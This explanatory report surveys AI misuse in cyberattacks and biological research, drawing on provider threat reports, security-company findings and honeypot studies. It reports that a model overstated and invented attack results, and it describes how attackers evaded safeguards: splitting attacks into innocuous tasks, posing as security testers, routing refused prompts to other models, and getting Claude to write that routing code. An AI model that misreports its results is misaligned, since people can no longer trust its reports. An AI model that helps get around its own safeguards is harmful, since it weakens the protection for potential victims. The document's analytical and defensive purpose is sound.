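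A provider needs confirmation from victims or public sources, not just its own logs, before it can say what an operation achieved. Attackers exaggerate, and models sometimes report successes that didn't happen. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes operators who asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones they had played no part in.

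Providers also face a difficult decision about when to ban an account. An immediate ban stops the harm sooner, but it warns the attackers before investigators have found their other accounts. After the ban, the provider can alert victims and share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as internet addresses and domain names. Defenders can search their own records for these traces to check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. The provider can also use the case to improve its classifiers so that they detect similar activity earlier.

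### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In the best-known case, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

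The attackers told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to divide each attack into small technical tasks and hand them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own, while the attackers' software kept track of the whole operation.

The group's sustained high volume of activity eventually exposed it. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation, using Claude to help analyse the data, and banned accounts as they found them. They also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

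The investigation lasted ten days, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it ran undetected. The group had enough time to finish some of its work, since there were signs that it had passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted, and the bans came too late to prevent the theft from the victims in those cases.

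Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. The person's share of the total time in these examples was between about 1% and 14%. This excludes the time people spent building the software, which may have been considerable.

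The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers criticised the report for including no indicators of compromise. This is a serious weakness, because defenders could not search for the same intruders or check Anthropic's account against their own records. The report also names no victims and doesn't explain why Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The estimate of the model's share is based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. These are good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of how many decisions the model made, since an ordinary script can also send several requests per second. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, which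 makes the model's contribution even harder to judge.

However, Anthropic has the logs, and it had little to gain by inventing a successful misuse of its own product. The report is convincing evidence that someone used Claude for a large espionage campaign, though the 80% to 90% figure is much less certain.

In response, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Its later report on other groups includes indicators of compromise for several of them, which addresses part of the criticism.

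### A Russian-linked group that rebuilt its tools

GTG-20006 spied on government, military and diplomatic organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic describes one of the group's operators as a Russian speaker. It says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links GTG-20006 to the hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which is tied to Russian foreign intelligence.

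The investigation found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations. It took email records from at least eight organisations and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It also took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the product was built.

GTG-20006 used AI to get around its victims' defences. Security products often recognise malware by comparing it with known examples. The group had AI agents check whether any product had detected its malware and, if so, alter and rebuild it until it went undetected. A list of malicious files may therefore be out of date soon after a provider shares it. The provider has an advantage because it can see the group repeatedly asking a model to make the malware harder to detect. Some authorised testers make similar requests, but such requests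 are much rarer than ordinary programming questions.

Anthropic says it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate. It doesn't say what first drew attention to the group or how long the group had been using Claude. The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, so a lot of harmful work got past the safeguards before Anthropic stopped it.

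A Microsoft report published in July 2026 partly supports this account. It covers one of the methods the group used, tampering with hotel WiFi systems to reach guests' devices. The report makes it more credible that such attacks took place, but only Anthropic's records can show what Claude contributed.

### Extortion with stolen keys

GTG-50014 is a set of criminal operators who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. In one case, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another operator broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

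During several break-ins, the attackers also stole API keys for AI models. An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, which bills the customer for the software's use of the model. The attackers used one stolen key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and continued an earlier attack on a nonprofit organisation.

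A stolen key gives attackers free computing power and hides them behind a real customer's account. That customer may have passed every identity check and built up a long record of harmless use. The customer's own requests are also mixed in with the attacker's, which makes the misuse harder to detect. A sudden change in the account's activity could be a better sign of misuse, although a customer launching a new product may also cause one.

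The response also has to be different because banning the account would cut off the victim, while cancelling the key stops the attackers and lets the customer create a new one. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the group, introduced measures to detect further misuse, and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims. It doesn't say whether its own systems or the key's owner detected the theft.

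Reviewing accounts the next day would have been too late to help the company that lost control of its cloud systems in three hours, but it might have protected organisations the group attacked later in the three weeks.

Other attackers also used stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, relied entirely on them for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend in with the key owners' traffic, and gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets. Anthropic says the attackers obtained the keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

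The published information on detection and delay is thin for all four groups:

| Group | What first drew attention | What is known about timing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Sustained activity | Ten-day investigation, start of campaign not given | Bans, notifications, improved classifiers |
| GTG-20006 | Not given | No overall length given | Disruption, stronger safeguards, shared intelligence |
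| GTG-50014 | Not given | One stolen key used for about three weeks | Bans, new detection measures, work with authorities and victims |
| GTG-50029 | Not given | About a month on stolen keys | Disruption, stronger safeguards, shared intelligence |

Three dates would make these cases much more informative: when the misuse began, when a safeguard first flagged it, and when the provider stopped it. The time between the first two would measure how quickly the detectors work, and the time between the last two, how quickly staff respond. A three-week delay could come from slow detection or slow response. The provider needs better detectors if they missed the activity, but more reviewers or better ways to rank their cases if a warning sat in a queue.

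### A year of banned accounts

A few cases can't show whether misuse is changing, so Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises the study, in which Guru and colleagues matched the activity on each account with techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

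Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose an inexperienced user with no harmful intent accidentally gets a model to produce a dangerous exploit. If the three parts were 0, 30 and 20, multiplying them would give 0, while adding them would give 50. They chose addition to keep such cases visible. The score therefore measures how concerning an account is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

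Most of the 832 accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network. Lateral movement was the technique most closely associated with a high risk score. Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores, but it received the maximum score of 100. Across all accounts, the correlation between score and number of techniques was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Guru and colleagues attribute GTG-1002's score to the way it chained its techniques together with little human input.

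A monitoring system that counts suspicious topics would have ranked GTG-1002 alongside many less dangerous users. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps on their own.

The share of accounts in the study with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their selection method could also have contributed, because they included only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques. An account that carries out a long attack leaves more detail than one that asks a few questions about malware. If Anthropic became better at recording long attacks during the year, the share would rise even if attackers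 behaved as before. The scores also draw partly on classifiers that Anthropic was changing over the same period.

Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. Their figures don't establish this, because they are shares of a selected group and leave out the total number of bans and users. The researchers also treat each account as one actor, although a single attacker can have several. The study is more useful for learning what malicious users ask for than for estimating how many there are.

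### What OpenAI and Google have reported

In October, shortly before Anthropic published the GTG-1002 case, OpenAI described less dramatic misuse in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The company said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including cyber, scam and propaganda operations. It found that attackers continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

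The two companies' findings can be reconciled. GTG-1002 also used familiar tools, and Anthropic says none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The change was in how much a small group could do, and how fast. Anthropic's cases suggest that models have since begun to supply a scarcer skill, finding previously unknown flaws. GTG-10007 used Claude to find such flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own test environment.

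OpenAI's more recent reports don't allow an up-to-date comparison. Its June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the one CNA covered in October both concern propaganda. OpenAI may have found fewer notable cyber cases, or it may have chosen to publish other cases.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026), points out that attackers often use different models for different parts of an operation, so any one provider may see too little of it to recognise the danger. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that ran a local model, out of AI providers' sight, on cloud systems it had broken into.

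Google has more sources of evidence because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for their victims. Google's September report draws on Mandiant's investigations, criminal forums and misuse of its own Gemini models, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). In one Gemini case, a China-linked espionage group tried to build a system to automate the early stages of a break-in.

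The latest edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared on 16 November. According to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, it describes a system that compares software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, and builds an attack on that flaw without human involvement. This puts people who haven't yet installed the update at risk. Google's chief threat analyst said attackers are still mostly exploiting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a much larger scale.

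Google and Anthropic both found attackers using PentAGI, a publicly available system for automated security testing. The two companies have different sources of evidence, so their agreement supports the claim that these tools have spread, although neither can say what share of attackers use them. Google says it responds to misuse of Gemini with classifiers, protections within the model and bans.

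### How far to trust a provider's own cases

Threat intelligence reports can show that a kind of misuse has happened, and sometimes how it got past the safeguards, but not how common it is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", because it selected the most notable and novel ones. Readers could therefore overestimate how sophisticated most attackers are.

The published cases are also biased in the opposite direction, because investigators can only choose from the cases they found. GTG-1002 attracted attention because it sustained so much activity, and a more patient group might have gone unnoticed. The published cases may therefore leave out careful misuse that was never detected, as well as routine misuse that nobody thought worth describing.

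The missing number is recall. If a provider finds *D* malicious accounts and its recall is *R*, the true number is

*M* = *D* / *R*

Suppose a provider finds 1,000 malicious accounts. If its recall is 50%, there were 2,000 in total, and if its recall is 5%, there were 20,000. If the provider finds 2,000 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have become twice as good at finding it. Calculating the base rate requires knowing both recall and the total number of active accounts. None of the three companies' reports gives an estimate of recall on live traffic.

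The same problem affects one of the September report's most reassuring statements, that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic points to the models' safeguards, which greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This explanation is plausible, because an attacker whose requests are repeatedly blocked has good reason to switch to another model.

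Restricted access may be just as important. Only selected partners could use the Mythos models. Because of Fable 5's June launch and suspension, attackers had at most about 65 days to misuse it during the period the report covers, compared with the full nine months for Anthropic's other models. Attackers did want the stronger models. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model before its release, and Anthropic says they all failed.

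Anthropic may also have missed some cases. Because blocked Fable 5 requests go to Opus 4.8, some attempts to misuse Fable could be recorded as use of an Opus model. Skilled attackers might be both more likely to seek out the strongest models and better at avoiding notice.

Anthropic could help outsiders choose between these explanations by publishing how many blocked requests on Fable 5 came from accounts it later banned for cyber misuse. A large number would suggest that attackers tried the model and the safeguards stopped them. A small number could mean either that few attackers tried or that Anthropic failed to recognise them. Anthropic could distinguish between these by having testers pose as patient attackers for several weeks, without warning its investigators, and counting how many the investigators find. The result would depend on how closely the testers resembled real attackers,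 but it would give a rough estimate of the share of attackers the investigators catch.

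## Biological misuse found on a live platform

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It believes that no private company had previously shared evidence of this kind publicly from its own platform. Unlike a cyberattack, whose victims can check a provider's report against their own records, biological research on a hosted model usually has no victim, so investigators have to judge the danger from the research plans and what they know about the user's account.

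The people involved are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could endanger them. In all five cases, someone had bypassed the controls that block access to Claude from countries Anthropic calls "unsupported regions".

### A blocked grant application

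In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants were interested in how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. Vaccine developers can use such research, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

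The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic's investigators continued because of the combination of the subject and the institute. They found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. The platform sent its traffic through US computers to hide its origin and used a service with zero data retention to hide its content.

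The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through grey-market resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals, and they had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were working from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists still reached Claude through partners with zero-retention service. The developers then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and wrote an automated test that failed if the platform sent Claude a prompt that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of this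 code because the developers presented it as a way to reduce needless refusals.

The chikungunya project also continued after the classifier blocked a request in May. Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs, which described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains. Anthropic cites this case as evidence that its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they cover. The original block supports that claim, but the later editing fits it less well, because Claude gave the same project some help under a different description. That description may have been accurate, and editing is a modest form of help.

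### Bird flu research on the weakest models

The same month, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was using Claude to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. People have almost no immunity to these viruses, and about half of confirmed human cases are fatal, but the viruses do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. Such research could help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural variant early, but it could also give someone the knowledge to create a similar one.

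The researcher worked at a credible institution. The account looked more suspicious because its owner connected through rented US servers and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Over several weeks, the researcher and Claude exchanged thousands of messages about planning studies, analysing data and writing up the work. Anthropic then banned the account.

All these exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the researcher had to use these models because of the classifiers on its stronger ones. Price or habit could also explain the choice, and a count of blocked attempts on the stronger models would help show which explanation is right. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and "primarily clerical", but it included study design, which most scientists would not call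 clerical.

The project was at a very early stage, but the research group probably had physical access to the viruses. In their threat models, providers often treat a lack of laboratory skill and materials as the main obstacle for a novice. This group seems to have had both already, so even modest help with planning could have been useful.

### An application drafted in an hour

In the third case, the classifier did not intervene. A user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans, in about an hour. The application came from a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The laboratory proposed to study genes that help these viruses evade the immune system, with the stated aim of weakening a virus by removing one of them. The same knowledge would be equally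 useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

Investigators learned more from the account than from the text. Someone had created it with a random email address shortly before using it, and the operator logged in through the same proxies as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller who passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and the grant application came from one of them.

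Brown and colleagues designed their monitor for cases where one attacker uses several accounts. A reseller's account poses the reverse problem, because many unrelated people share it. A monitor that adds up evidence on that account combines their activity, so harmless customers could look guilty and a dangerous project could be missed among their requests.

The case is also relevant to Anthropic's practice of sending blocked requests to a less capable model. In August, The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that Claude Fable 5 routes dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. A virology question blocked on Fable 5 could therefore go to Opus 5, the model that drafted this application. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, but they classified the application as acceptable.

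### Toxin research that passed by design

The last two cases concerned toxins, which can't spread from person to person. In one, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from several groups of animals, then a system for generating optimised versions. The researcher's stated goal was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. But the atlas also covered molecules that cause paralysis, and some of the possible products derive from export-controlled toxins.

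Anthropic had other reasons for concern. International compliance assessments had raised questions about this class of toxins and about the use of AI for biological weapons in the researcher's location. The researcher had also cited articles on the dual-use risks of protein design and shared information with Claude showing that the work was part of a state-supported programme.

In the other case, a researcher redesigned several toxins by computer for a national research programme. Most of this work also had a stated therapeutic purpose. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

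The classifier barely interfered with either project, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic built it to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but these users were experts working on new compounds.

Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide whether the toxin research was dangerous. If the same scientists had worked in a supported country, Anthropic would have had to make that decision based on the biology alone.

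### What the 30-day sweep adds

The five cases were selected, so they don't show how much research of this kind takes place on Claude. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in the second group, but it must be fewer than half, or about 17 at most.

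Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning, which at least doubles the number.

The sweep does not measure how common biological misuse is, because it started from institutions that Anthropic already considered adversarial and could include only activity that Anthropic could link to them. It would miss research by an institution that hid its identity well, or by a person with no institution.

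That second gap matters because the five published cases also involve only trained scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 experts on national security, who thought AI's chief threat in this area was that it lowered the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Novices may be missing from the published cases because Anthropic's classifiers stopped them so early that there was little to investigate, because they rarely try, or because Anthropic found such cases but considered them less notable than the five it published.

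### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Anthropic argues that an openly stated wish to cause harm is usually a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a skilled one would present the work as medicine or defence. The scientists doing the work might not know its real purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

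This makes it hard for any researcher to look innocent. If an innocent transcript can also indicate skilled deception, the transcript can't clear anyone, and investigators have to rely on other signals. Those signals are informative only if they appear more often in weapons work than in ordinary research:

new odds = old odds × P(signal | weapons work) / P(signal | ordinary research)

These users hid their location, but any scientist in an unsupported region has to do this to use Claude, whatever the research is for. The probability of evasion is therefore close to 1 for both weapons work and other research, so finding it hardly changes the odds. If one in 100 research projects in these regions served a weapons programme, an investigator who learned that a project's staff had evaded the regional block should still put the chance that it served one at about one in 100. A signal that was four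 times as common in weapons work would raise that chance to about 4%.

The other signals in the five cases may be more informative, but each has an ordinary explanation too.

| Signal | Case | Possible ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A military institute was to host the work | Chikungunya | Armed forces study diseases that threaten their troops |
| Refused requests went to another model | Chikungunya | Filters also refuse harmless biology |
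| Research outputs stressed lost functions | Chikungunya | The description may have been accurate |
| Progress reports kept the agents vague | Toxin redesign | The researcher may have been protecting unpublished work |

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, similarly told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the evasion could reflect secrecy, which can indicate a weapons programme, or simply scientists' wish to use the best tools available. He thought it would be a leap to infer a secret programme from the cases without seeing the researchers' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. An expert in AI and biosecurity who asked Gounder for anonymity said the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues get.

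Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, was much more certain. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, though he found gain-of-function work at a military institution concerning.

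Anthropic's conclusion is also narrower than Weber's. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to states of concern are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evading its access controls, not as evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. The five cases support this conclusion if one accepts Anthropic's judgement about which states and institutions are of concern.

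### Whether trusted access is the only safe option

Anthropic also thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably identify a user's purpose in technical dual-use work.

The orthopoxvirus and toxin cases support part of this argument. The classifier let the work through based on the text, but most of the concern was about the accounts and institutions involved. A broader classifier could have blocked all three projects, but it would also have blocked a lot of research on medicines.

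*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company later loosened the rules. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 was still not usable for professional research or drug development because so much dual-use work went to a weaker model.

Scientists have described how such restrictions hinder their work. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a post published on the Effective Altruism Forum before the report, discussed what happens when safeguards against biological harm also restrict research aimed at preventing disease. Two weeks after Anthropic published its cases, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reported a test of models on a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered.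 A molecular biologist scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best answers from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%.

The test had only one question and one grader, and neither post was a reply to Anthropic's report. But it gives an example of how easily a user can switch to another developer's model after a refusal. The developers of the chikungunya platform had already built this switch into their software. Restricting Claude could matter more for advanced work, where it might still have a lead. The five cases don't show how much the researchers could have done with other models.

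The word "only" is the hardest part of Anthropic's conclusion to defend, because the cases don't rule out other options. A working regional block would have prevented all five without any special programme for biology. Stricter identity checks on ordinary accounts and action against resellers could improve the block, although the chikungunya platform's quick return suggests that this would be difficult.

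Developers could also rely more on later review. Anthropic found the last four cases after the researchers had got help from its models, and biological projects usually take long enough for a ban to interrupt them. However, a ban can't take back a finished grant application. Zero data retention also hid much of the chikungunya platform's traffic from reviewers. Anthropic calls data retention necessary for identifying misuse in biology, but its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published the same month, says eligible customers can use that model with zero retention until a new storage system is ready.

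A trusted-access programme that checked only scientific credentials might have admitted several of these users, because they were real scientists, mostly with credible institutional ties. The programme would also have to judge applicants' institutions and governments, and prevent approved users from reselling access. Weber wants providers to limit such tools to trusted researchers and to deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea, because he says those countries continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Providers could apply that policy without proving what any one scientist intended, but it would also exclude scientists in those countries who do ordinary medical research.

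The cases are therefore good evidence that a provider needs more information than a classifier can get from a conversation, but weaker evidence that trusted access is the only way to use that information. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic itself recommends combining filters on the highest-risk content with trusted access for beneficial uses of it.

### Checking Anthropic's account

Outsiders can't verify most of this. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an unnamed user of the social network X who accused the media of repeating claims from Anthropic "that cannot be verified". The critic has a point, because although Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of its cyber cases, it withheld the details that would let anyone identify the biological research.

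Anthropic's reason for withholding them is sound. If the scientists are innocent, publishing their names next to the words "biological weapons" could ruin their careers or do them worse harm. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report in advance. Monarez told Volz that it gave real-world support to fears about bad actors covertly using AI to develop pathogens. But reviewing a report is a much weaker check than examining the conversations and account records behind it.

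Anthropic also had commercial reasons to publish, since looking vigilant would benefit a company in its position. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have*, notes that Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn, and that the report appeared two days after one of its researchers announced he was resigning over safety concerns. The report's conclusion also favours a product that Anthropic was already preparing, since it had set up a biology access programme for Claude Mythos 5.1 with the US government.

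However, much of the account is embarrassing for Anthropic. A banned operator returned within days, Claude wrote code that helped the operator get around Claude's refusals, and the classifier let most of the toxin work through. A company inventing cases to advertise its safeguards would probably have chosen more flattering ones. The events therefore probably happened roughly as described, but these admissions are weaker evidence that Anthropic interpreted the research correctly.

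The best outside check on the chikungunya case would be the records of the company whose model served as the fallback. They could show whether Claude's refusals kept the researchers from getting answers or only sent them to another model. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't name the fallback model or say whether it answered the refused requests. OpenAI's threat reports from June and October concern propaganda, so they don't help answer this question.

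Other critics accepted the findings but objected to relying so heavily on companies' goodwill. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and worse news that no US policy requires developers to have their models assessed for biological risks to national security. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, as saying that the country was counting on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily.

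## What outsiders can see, and what developers must report

Nobody outside Anthropic could have found its five biology cases. In cybersecurity, outsiders have more evidence, because attackers leave traces on their own servers, on the computers they hijack and on the forums where they trade. Security companies have used all three sources to study misuse without access to developers' logs.

### Attackers who left their servers open

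CrowdStrike, a US security company, studied four previously unreported hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026. NDTV reports that all four had left the servers behind their AI tools open to anyone on the web. This let CrowdStrike's researchers examine what the groups were doing and identify the models they used.

kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, an article on a Belarusian computing site, describes the targets. One attacker went after at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one of them. The attacker had paired two Claude Code agents, one to choose the next step from a prepared plan and the other to carry it out. A Russian-speaking group could start a seven-stage attack with a single command, and it stole data about the corporate customers of a US software company.

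An attacker in Indonesia with limited technical skill broke into several Indonesian government domains, relying on more than 800 ready-made "skills" for Claude Code, mostly from public repositories. The attacker sometimes had to push the model to keep trying. This looks like the uplift to novices described in threat models, but nobody knows how far the same person would have got with ordinary hacking tools. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said none of the four campaigns needed new techniques or unknown flaws.

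The open servers also showed that the groups used several models, including versions of Claude and the open-weight DeepSeek models, and took advantage of differences in their safeguards. A single provider can't see this. When a model refuses a request and the user goes quiet, the provider may conclude that its safeguards worked, although the attacker has taken the request elsewhere. The groups nearly always chose older models, which Meyers attributes partly to cost. Anthropic likewise found that most of the misuse it disrupted was not on its strongest models.

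Four groups are a small sample, and attackers who secure their servers won't appear in a study like this. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to be cautious about its forecast that, within a year, even low-skilled attackers will run campaigns on a scale that used to require organised criminals or state-linked groups.

A later investigation found more exposed systems. According to PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026), the security company NorForge identified more than 20 open control panels for Cairn, an AI hacking system, that were probably connected to malicious activity. Reuters reviewed one hacker's activity and identified several targets, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacker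 had reached only a separate site with product support information. Such statements are a useful check on what attackers claim, although companies have reasons to play down a break-in.

### Estimating what a provider misses

Outside discoveries could help estimate recall, the number missing from providers' own reports. Suppose outsiders find *n* groups using a provider's model, and the provider had already acted against *m* of them before anyone told it. Then

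Recall ≈ *m* / *n*

Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If outsiders found 20 groups and the provider already knew of eight, its estimated recall would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. The estimate would probably be too high, because a group careless enough to leave its server open is likely also easier for the provider to notice. Only the provider knows *m*, the number of these groups it had already found, so it would have to publish that number.

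One recent case suggests providers miss large operations. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* reports that Straiker, a security startup, found a gang using AI agents against more than 400 institutions in Latin America. Anthropic blocked the gang's access to Claude after Straiker shared its research. Anthropic may have banned some of the gang's accounts earlier, but the gang evidently still had access.

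### Decoys and stolen access

Some attackers don't need their own account because they use models that someone else pays for, a practice known as LLMjacking. Symantec studied this with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. In summer 2026, an attack program connected to the decoy and sent it a full set of instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the instructions were to find targets, steal databases and passwords, install software for mining cryptocurrency, and continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

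Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. This is good evidence that attackers look for unprotected models, but it doesn't show how many attackers there are, since one attacker can send many requests from changing addresses. The honeypot didn't carry out the instructions it received, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted to do but not whether it would have worked.

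Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports similar activity in a separate experiment, in which three operators hijacked the researchers' decoys between March and May 2026. Two connected automated hacking frameworks, and the third connected a coding agent with instructions designed to suppress refusals.

Attackers have many real servers to choose from. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting models on your own hardware. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Many of these servers probably run models too small to help much in a serious attack, but an attacker who finds one with a capable model gets free computing power with no provider monitoring its use.

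When attackers steal access to a commercial model, their requests still pass through the provider's filters. The clearest example in Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* is a CrowdStrike case from May 2026.

An attacker obtained a long-term key to a company's cloud account. The cloud service at first blocked access to its AI models, so the attacker gained wider permissions and completed the access requirements in the victim's name. The account then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed it down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the attacker's customers.

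The cloud host and the model's developer may each see only part of such a theft. The host can see the change in permissions, while the developer may see only a business customer whose traffic has suddenly grown.

### What criminals discuss

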